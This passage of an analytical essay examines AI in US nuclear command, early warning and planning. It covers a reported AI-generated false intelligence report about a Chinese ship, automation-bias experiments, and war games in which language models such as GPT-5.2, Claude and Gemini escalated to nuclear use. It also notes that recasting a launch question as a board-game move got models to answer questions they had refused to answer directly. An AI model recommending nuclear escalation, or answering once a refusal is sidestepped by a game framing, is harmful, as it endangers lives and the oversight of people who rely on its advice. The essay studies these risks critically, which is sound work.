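An error could also enter when the report is drafted. A language model condensing the 100 pages could drop a qualification after the red team has finished its review. The director who signs the report might notice the omission, and so might the specialist who wrote the qualification, if that person sees the final text.

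From this point, the people reading the reports have less time to examine the physics. The two secretaries must send the reports, unchanged, to the president by 1 February, and the president must forward them to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the laboratory heads and the STRATCOM commander must brief the defence committees by 30 March. The rule against changes stops officials from softening bad news, but it also means that a mistake reaches the president and Congress uncorrected unless someone notices it and adds a comment. Because the reports are classified, scientists without clearance can't help find mistakes.

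The process is better at catching false alarms than false reassurance. If a model wrongly predicts a defect, engineers can inspect real components and find nothing. A director who thinks only an underground nuclear test would settle the matter has to name the specific test and explain why no alternative would work. If the model wrongly predicts that a component is fine, nobody has a particular reason to look for the defect, though routine inspections or a red team might still find it.

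The assessment can influence war plans through STRATCOM's part of it. If one type of weapon has a deficiency, the commander's report must discuss whether other types or other measures could do the job. A wrong laboratory result could therefore eventually lead planners to assign a different warhead to a target, but that takes months and many people have to agree.

### Through conventional systems

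An ordinary intelligence report can move much faster than a stockpile assessment, and it may get much less review. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false and an analyst had produced it with AI, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

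According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

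CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources, and the other outlets that carried it repeated CNN without confirming it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. An analyst could also have misread a manifest without any AI. But the second use of AI, which put the chatbot's guess into the format of a standard intelligence report, may have mattered as much as the first, because readers normally take that format as a sign that someone has checked the contents.

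Other officials described conditions that could easily lead to this happening again. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output, and that several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to give AI models to its three million military and civilian personnel "at all classification levels", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

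Under the institution test, this case falls outside nuclear command because Special Operations Command doesn't run the launch chain and the chatbot had no assigned function in it. Yet a fight over the ship would have set two nuclear-armed states against each other, and the president's advisers would have entered that crisis believing the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapon. Shanahan had warned the year before that large language models seem distant from nuclear operations but may be the more immediate and underestimated risk, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

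Shanahan also wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes in the same article from General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, who said the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan may mean only the last, formal steps of a decision. The European Leadership Network (2025) thinks the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are probably considering AI both within NC3 and in the systems that feed into it.

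A conventional weapon can also influence the other side's leader. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk separate from AI in NC3. One reason, according to Kimball, is that autonomous weapons with AI-generated targeting plans could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. Suppose a targeting model fails to recognise that a bunker belongs to an adversary's nuclear command network, and an ordinary airstrike destroys it. The adversary's leader hears that a nuclear attack may be starting, though the attacker's president may not have heard about the bunker at all. An influence test that considers only one's own leader would miss this risk.

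People can also blame AI for too much. In late February 2026, a missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children, in a war in which the US military reportedly used AI for target selection on a large scale. Investigators found that the main failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that didn't share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Better software might have found the note. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and this target would have been on a list chosen in advance. Showing that AI influenced a decision requires identifying a particular output and explaining what would have happened without it.

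### Is the influence test too wide?

The best argument against the influence test is that, taken literally, it would forbid ordinary computing. A weather forecast can change a bomber's route, and a search engine can determine which report an adviser reads first. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles. No one can check the encryption of a launch order by hand in the seconds it takes to send. When an analyst writes a summary, nobody knows whether it will reach the president. Official promises to keep humans in control of whatever is "critical to informing" a nuclear decision have the same problem.

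A ban this wide could also do harm. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the two sides in a 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, disagreed over whether AI should have even a limited role in processing intelligence about a possible attack. Those in favour argued that faster processing would give the president more time to think. If that is true, banning the software would take away some of the time people need for checking.

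An alternative to simply allowing or forbidding the software is to grade it on two measures. The first is the consequence of the worst plausible error. The second is the time needed for a check divided by the time available. Suppose an analysis of a foreign missile takes three days to check. If planners have six months, the ratio is about 1/60 and there is ample time. If the president has ten minutes, the ratio is 432. The analysis and the model are the same in both cases, so the grade must apply to a particular use of the model.

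Ordinary software testing is enough when little is at stake. When an error would be serious but there is time to check, the people responsible can name the tool and have someone verify the result by another method. The strictest treatment would apply only when an error would be catastrophic and nobody could check in time. In those cases, a trained model should either be excluded or never be the only basis for what the leader hears.

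The time to check has to include checks made in advance, and most ordinary computing then passes. Without those checks, encryption would be a counterexample, since a failure could be catastrophic and there is no time to check when an order is sent. But encryption follows fixed rules, which engineers can test for years beforehand. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of old forecasts with the actual weather. Much less advance checking is possible for a language model's answer to a question that nobody has asked yet.

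Grading still depends on a guess about how much time there will be. A summary that sits on a desk for a week in one crisis may reach the president in ten minutes in another. If officials always assume the shortest time, nearly every language model in military intelligence gets the strictest grade, and the objection applies again. They will underrate the cases that matter most if they assume a typical week instead. I don't think this problem has a clean solution, but a less burdensome measure would help in both cases. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

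A note that a chatbot had identified the Chinese ship's cargo might have made officials look more closely before the aircraft took off. But Shanahan's rule, as he states it, would not have covered the ship report, which wasn't an assessment of nuclear options. He acknowledges that AI outputs made for other purposes can end up in nuclear planning without attribution. And once most reports carry a note about AI, people will stop reading it. It would be more useful to mark which claims came from a model and which document a reader would need to check them. For the ship, that would have been the intelligence on its manifest, which the analyst already had.

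## AI in early warning and attack assessment

Officers who judge a missile warning have minutes to do it and can check it only against more sensor data, whereas the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship could recheck the intelligence on its cargo. Software already does much of the sorting of satellite data before it reaches those officers, and several American projects would use trained models for more of this sorting.

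### From a heat source to an attack estimate

An infrared satellite detects any strong source of heat, so the hard part is rejecting everything that isn't a missile. The Defense Support Program, whose last two satellites the Space Force retired in September 2026, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). The newer SBIRS system produces some 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch, Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. Better sensors alone won't solve this. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence technology publication C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. He was promoting his company's filter, but the point is plausible, since a more sensitive sensor can detect fainter fires as well as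 fainter rockets.

Northrop's filter is a trained classifier that compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed, motion and altitude, with logs of past operations and labels the track real or false. According to Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, a trial on more than 100,000 tracks showed that the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events. That would leave about 240 false alarms per launch.

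The strength of the trial's evidence depends on how many of the tracks were real launches. If the mix was the same as in daily operations, only about 83 were, and by the 3/*n* rule the filter could still be missing up to 3.6% of real launches. If half the tracks were real, it could be missing up to about 0.006%.

Agahi describes two further uses. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, though this would help less with a new missile whose signature nobody has recorded. It could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so this could be one of the more useful uses of AI.

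The next job is to estimate where the missiles are going. This needs little AI, because a missile's path after its motor burns out follows from its position and velocity. But small measurement errors shift the result a lot. For a missile flying 10,000 kilometres, an error of one metre per second in a measured speed of about 7,200 metres per second moves the predicted impact by roughly six kilometres. An error of ten metres per second moves it by 60, enough to confuse a missile base with a nearby city. A trained model might help by measuring the track more precisely or by separating objects that fly close together, which also affects the count of incoming warheads. The model can't be used to work out from the track why someone launched. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

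### What is in use and what is only proposed

According to the Federation of American Scientists' report on its NC3 workshop, the United States uses rule-based "classic" AI to merge data from several command centres for early warning. The military is probably also exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI.

Northrop's filter is the best-documented step beyond fixed rules. Reim writes that the company planned to install it in the SBIRS ground stations and start operational use in 2025. No clear public source confirms that this happened, and in November 2026 Agahi still treated the filter's success as an open question. In September 2025 the squadron that handles satellite missile warning in Colorado accepted new data-processing software as part of FORGE, the replacement ground system. Space Operations Command says the software improved speed and accuracy,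 but processing can be made faster without AI.

A much more ambitious system exists only as a request to companies. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked for software that would merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit wants the alerts within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. They should suit "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", so the same product could wait for an analyst's approval, act unless someone stops it, or run with nobody involved. Military Times connects the project to conventional missile defence in wars like those in Ukraine and Iran, not to nuclear warning, but a system that tracks missile threats from space could serve both.

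The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that AI is entering systems that predict nuclear launches. The magazine infers this from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, not from official confirmation. Predicting a launch is harder than early warning because satellites have no hot exhaust to detect yet and radars have no missile in flight to confirm.

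### What one alarm proves

The real error rates of warning systems aren't public, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the cases a warning system judges is a real attack. A sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and in 1 of every 1,000 cases with no attack. Even with a sensor this accurate, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is only about 1%.

If 100 of ten million cases are attacks, the sensor catches 99 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, because so many of the cases are not attacks.

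| Evidence | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |
| Two sensors read through one model | 98 | about 5,000 | about 2% |

The second row assumes a second sensor that has the same error rates but fails for unrelated reasons. It repeats only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, so about ten remain. In the third row, both feeds pass through one AI model, and half of the false alarms on the first feed also occur on the second.

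Multiplying odds gives the same result. The chance of an alarm is 0.99 during an attack and 0.001 when there is none, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001 = 990. Two independent alarms raise the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to 0.0099 and then to 9.8, which is a 91% probability of attack. If half of the cases that cause a false first alarm also cause a false second one, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.5, or about 2.

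This is why dual phenomenology uses two different kinds of sensor. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket to an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. If even 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second, the chance that two alarms indicate a real attack drops from 91% to about 50%.

An AI model can make one sensor's report depend on another's even if nobody intends it. In real launches, a radar track normally follows an infrared alarm, so a model trained on both feeds together will learn to associate the two. If the infrared alarm is false, the model may then classify an ambiguous radar echo as a missile partly because of that alarm, and the officer will see what look like two independent confirmations.

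Combining the data may reveal a real launch from two faint signals that are each too weak to trigger an alarm. A rule that requires two separate alarms would ignore those signals, and in the example it also misses 2% of attacks, where one sensor would miss 1%. The military could use a combined model to search for faint signals while still requiring two separately trained models, one for each kind of sensor, to confirm an attack. Engineers could also give the combined model false infrared tracks with ordinary radar noise and count how often its reading of the radar changes. About 3,000 trials without a change would show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 false tracks affect the radar reading, at least for the kinds of false track the engineers tested.

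### The false alarms of 1960 and 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a missile attack. The alarm was at level 5, meaning a 99.9% likelihood of attack, according to *Man and Machine* (2013). By the usual account, the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, and officers doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

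The 99.9% figure may have been the most dangerous part of the warning. The sensor in the example stays silent in 99.9% of cases without an attack, yet when it raises an alarm, the chance of attack is only 1%. For an alarm to indicate a 99.9% chance of attack, given the same prior chance, the radar could raise a false alarm in only about 1 of 100 million cases without an attack. No one could have known that a radar that had just entered service was that reliable. The confidence scores that the Pentagon now wants on its alerts could mislead people in the same way unless the developers state the prior chance of attack they assumed.

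In the other famous case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts that a siren went off and a large red screen flashed "launch". The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from clouds for the false alarm.

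In both cases people used knowledge that wasn't in the sensor data, about where Khrushchev was or how a war would begin. This is an advantage over a classifier that receives only tracks. But Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack by five missiles, for example one aimed at the Soviet leadership. A rule against reporting an attack until radar confirms it would also have stopped the 1983 alarm, without depending on who was on duty.

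The historical record can't show how often people would dismiss a warning of a real nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever faced one. A warning system that never reported an attack would have the same perfect record as the officers who ignored false alarms.

Outside nuclear warning, people have overridden a machine that was correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, operators made the opposite error and went along with a system that was wrong.

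### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the kind of mistake made with Patriot automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite, rejecting a machine's output even though it is reliable, is called algorithm aversion. Most of the older experiments involved pilots or doctors.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had to identify aircraft in pictures as belonging to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still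 in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving advice from an AI. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The result is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. Changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, as it was about half the time. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than flipping a coin, so it was sensible for many of them to listen to an algorithm that had "undergone extensive testing".

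Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The figures were 8.3% and 18.2% when the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

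The cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. The cadets receive training in AI and military decisions, but the academy also selects them, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

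The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. I would not rely on these two numbers, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, I would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it may therefore have been counted as "rejecting" correct advice.

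Neither experiment is much like a missile warning. Wrong answers had no serious consequences, and participants could see the aircraft, whereas a warning officer can't see the missile. The design also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. These errors are the main concern with a filter like Northrop's, because if it wrongly discards a real track, the operator may never see the track and so can't question the decision.

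A highly accurate system may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may stop checking a warning filter that has correctly discarded false tracks every day for ten years.

Language models could add to the problem because they give reasons for their advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make this advice seem more credible than that of older automated systems. It also cites earlier research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are mentally overloaded. The worry is reasonable, but there seems to be no published experiment in which military staff judge a missile warning with a language model's help. Participants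 in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop agreed that more psychological research was needed on how people react to the way AI presents information.

### Whether better sensing buys time

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out supporters' argument that AI in early warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer chances of an accidental war. Fewer missed attacks would give an enemy less reason to strike first, because it would be less likely to expect to go undetected.

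False alarms and missed attacks can both fall only if the software gets more information out of the data. Any filter can cut false alarms by discarding more tracks, but it will then miss more attacks, so a claim about false alarms means little without the miss rate. Even a real improvement may matter less than how the military connects the system. Suppose Northrop's 80% reduction applied to the sensor in the example, with no extra misses. One alarm would then mean about a 5% chance of attack instead of 1%. Alarms from two improved sensors would mean a more than 99% chance if the sensors were independent, but only about 9% if they shared a model that repeated half of one sensor's false alarms in the other. Two of the original sensors gave 91% when independent.

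The argument about time has a similar weakness. If existing tools took a full minute to do what the Pentagon's proposed system should do in five seconds, the president would gain at most 55 seconds, and only if nobody else in the chain used them up. Some participants in the workshop feared that AI would shorten the time for a decision, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions. An alert with a high confidence score could reach commanders while the missiles are still below the radars' horizon. If commanders start the conferences at once, the radar evidence will arrive after people have begun to make up their minds.

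An adversary can take away more decision time than software saves. According to Eurasia Review, Admiral Correll, the STRATCOM commander, listed counter-space weapons and contests over the electromagnetic spectrum among the things that shorten the time for decisions. If an enemy blinds a warning satellite, a model can make better use of the remaining radar data, but it can't replace the kind of evidence the satellite provided.

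The workshop participants pointed out that governments can give leaders more time to decide without using AI, and the report recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine before adopting it. A president who was prepared to wait for the first detonations and rely on submarines for any retaliation would not have to decide within ten minutes of a warning. The United States might lose many of its land-based missiles by waiting, but radars would have time to confirm or contradict the satellite warning, and if nothing landed, the president would know the alarm was false.

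## AI in nuclear planning and strategy

A president who decides to wait will still choose from plans that other people wrote, mostly months or years earlier. Military planners select the targets, assign weapons to them and group the attacks into options. Other officials and analysts estimate how an adversary would respond, test ideas in war games and write the doctrine on when and how to use nuclear weapons. All of these people have far more time to check an AI system's work than a warning officer does. But once a model's estimate is part of a finished plan, perhaps nobody will look at it again until a crisis.

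### How a model can shape the menu

Suppose planners want options for destroying a command bunker and tell a model to discard any with less than a 90% chance of success. The model estimates 92% for an attack that would kill 400,000 people and 88% for one that would kill 20,000, so it discards the second, and the president sees only the first. Nobody mentions that an attack with a chance of success four percentage points lower would have killed 380,000 fewer people, or that the model's estimates could easily be wrong by more than four points. People set the cutoff and the president makes the final choice, but the model has removed an option the president might have preferred.

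Adding or removing an option can also change how the others look. Suppose a president tends to avoid extremes and picks the middle of three options, which hit 5, 20 and 80 targets. If a model drops the smallest option and adds one that hits 300, the middle option now hits 80 targets instead of 20.

Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council who now works at Sandia, describes similar uses in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. During a nuclear war, AI could advise that some targets matter little for the president's political aim, or that earlier strikes have already destroyed others. People would struggle to keep track of which targets have been destroyed by themselves, because one explosion can destroy a neighbouring target or another incoming warhead.

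Vaddi also thinks AI could reduce the number of weapons a plan needs. Suppose a truck carrying a missile can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, and 20 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion. The truck could then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen. If one warhead can destroy a truck within 5 kilometres, planners need seven to cover the whole circle. If faster analysis cuts the delay to 10 minutes, they need only one. Vaddi suggests that a conventional weapon already circling nearby might destroy the truck instead, which would free the nuclear weapon reserved for that target. But the adversary would still be losing nuclear missiles and might respond accordingly.

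Looking about 30 years ahead, Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A" and autonomous systems then attacking its targets without separate approval for each one. He says no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy now. With such weapons, the people and software that wrote option 1A would have settled most of the details of the attack before the president saw the option.

### Which planning tools are in use

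The US military already uses AI to plan conventional operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They said AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" to such work, though it had made some progress in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The military also used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

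Analysts outside the planning staffs use AI to study nuclear strategy. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes giving a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then using it to explore American strategy in a 2030 war over Taiwan and a 2035 conflict with both China and Russia. In *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues present a prototype that uses an older kind of computer model to simulate the decision-makers in a crisis. They designed it to flag strategies that are riskier than they look rather than to find good ones.

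None of these accounts describes AI being used to write actual nuclear war plans. That use can't be ruled out, because the plans are secret and STRATCOM has said it intends to use AI to speed up decision-making, which could include planning. Vaddi says AI is "slowly crawling into the nuclear decision support space" but doesn't name a system.

### Payne's simulated crises

Most of the public evidence on how language models handle nuclear strategy comes from games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, now several generations old, run eight invented nations in three scenarios. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

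In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, before seeing what the other side had done. The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They read a description of each action but did not see the value, between −95 and 1,000, that the program gave it.

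Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 in which it reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
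| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical use. No model chose any of the eight concessions. When one side took any nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated 25% of the time.

The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's range for tactical use, 450 and above, includes two actions that are only threats, at 850 and 950. He mentions three cases in which a side threatened strategic strikes when no one had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games that went no further, models used nuclear weapons in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. King's College London reported in its press release that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the games. This is a different result with the same percentage, since both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games.

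The share of games that include nuclear use also depends on how long the games are. Payne's averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear use, 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include it at least once. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* estimates from Payne's charts that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or worse in at most 11% of its actions. Choices in a crisis aren't independent, but a model can still use a nuclear weapon in nearly every game even if it usually chooses something else.

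### How the rules and prompts encouraged escalation

Payne's scoring rewards the more aggressive side. In each turn, territory shifts towards whoever took the higher-valued action, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. If one side launches a major conventional assault (80) and the other makes a symbolic concession (−5), the second side loses ground. If the second side instead responds with a limited nuclear strike (450), it gains ground. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. The models couldn't see the action values, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. They never made a concession, but the scoring makes this weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis where concessions could help them.

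Another rule rewards a side for being willing to cross the nuclear threshold. Until someone has used a nuclear weapon, the program scores a threat against cities as a much milder threat, at 350 instead of 850. Payne did this because he thinks such threats become credible only through action. Building this theory of deterrence into the scoring made the models' behavior less useful as a test of it.

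Accidents can also only escalate the conflict. When a model takes a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, and never replaces it with a lower one. By the forum post's count, this happened 46 times. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars, after the model had chosen a final warning in one case and multiple tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

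Some of the prompts come close to telling the models to use nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the prompt tells the model that its opponent may launch within hours, that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". A model that launches may simply be following the prompt.

Payne found that GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. He takes this as a warning that a model can seem restrained until time runs short. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. They included the first-strike scenario and one in which defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. That would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline, which other researchers could try because he has published his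 code.

The rules don't fully explain how the models played. Under the same scoring, GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines and lost all four it played against other models, while Claude escalated and won all six of its own. Payne's games are good evidence that models differ, but much weaker evidence of how often any of them would recommend nuclear use outside the game.

### Later tests and human comparisons

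League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Livermore, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

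League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game cause escalation more than the model's own tendencies do. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay that League and Dawson quote, blame training data full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. Both explanations could be right, since the goal may determine whether a model plays to win, and the training data may determine how. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, whereas Payne used a fixed list, so their test doesn't replicate his. They estimate that a few hundred runs of one model could show which change mattered.

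Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. They ran each prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend that the country not escalate, or that it threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

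Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear force much more often, 8 to 22% of the time depending on the model. Payne's 95% is higher partly because it is measured per game rather than per answer. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each of 31 independent choices would use one in about 47% of games. The rest of the difference could come from the scoring, the prompts or the models.

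The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that the gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

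The language of the prompt can also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. All nine answered when it was presented as a game. Simulations like these may therefore remove a restraint that models show when asked directly.

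There is little evidence on whether people would do better. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a critical Substack post, reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with 214 national security experts. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive, but the crisis in that study, between the United States and China, offered no nuclear options. These studies therefore don't support the claim by Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, in the ChinaTalk discussion that recent studies show AI to be substantially more prone to nuclear use than humans in war games.

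### From a model's answer to a staff's plan

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that experiments like Payne's test a role no government is likely to give a machine. Payne agrees, telling Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but he says that language models already advise human strategists. The games don't show how people use that advice. A planning staff chooses the question, supplies its own documents and edits the answer, and a commander may reject the result. Jensen and colleagues note that a model set up this way could behave differently from the ones they tested.

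Staff might weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a war game from an earlier study. But an officer who already favors a nuclear threat can also keep asking the model until it recommends one. If a model does so 20% of the time, the chance of at least one such answer in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The officer could then present that answer as independent support for the plan. A record of every run would expose this.

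To measure how a model affects an institution, researchers would have to give similar planning staffs the same task, some with a model and some without, and compare the options they send to a commander. The simulations described here didn't do this.

They also don't show whether planners lose skill when a model drafts for them, which is plausible. League and Dawson agree with a proposal by Panda and Reddie that, in war games, people should make the strategic decisions while machines turn them into legal moves. This saves time, but turning an intention into a detailed plan is also how a junior planner learns that a target is out of range or that two warheads would arrive too close together. Someone who has only edited drafts may miss such mistakes even without automation bias. In a war, the president might also ask STRATCOM for a new option when the model is unavailable. One could test for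 lost skill by taking the model away from experienced users and counting how many planted errors they find, compared with planners who had always worked without it.

### Can a rule keep AI out of strategy?

A rule keeping AI out of nuclear strategy would be hard to write because analysts already use general models for research and drafting. Suppose one officer asks a chatbot to translate a Chinese paper on doctrine, and another asks it how China would respond to a strike. A ban might cover only the second request, but a translation that turns "may respond" into "will respond" could change the estimate of China's intentions just as much. A third officer might never use a chatbot but still borrow an idea that an analyst got from one.

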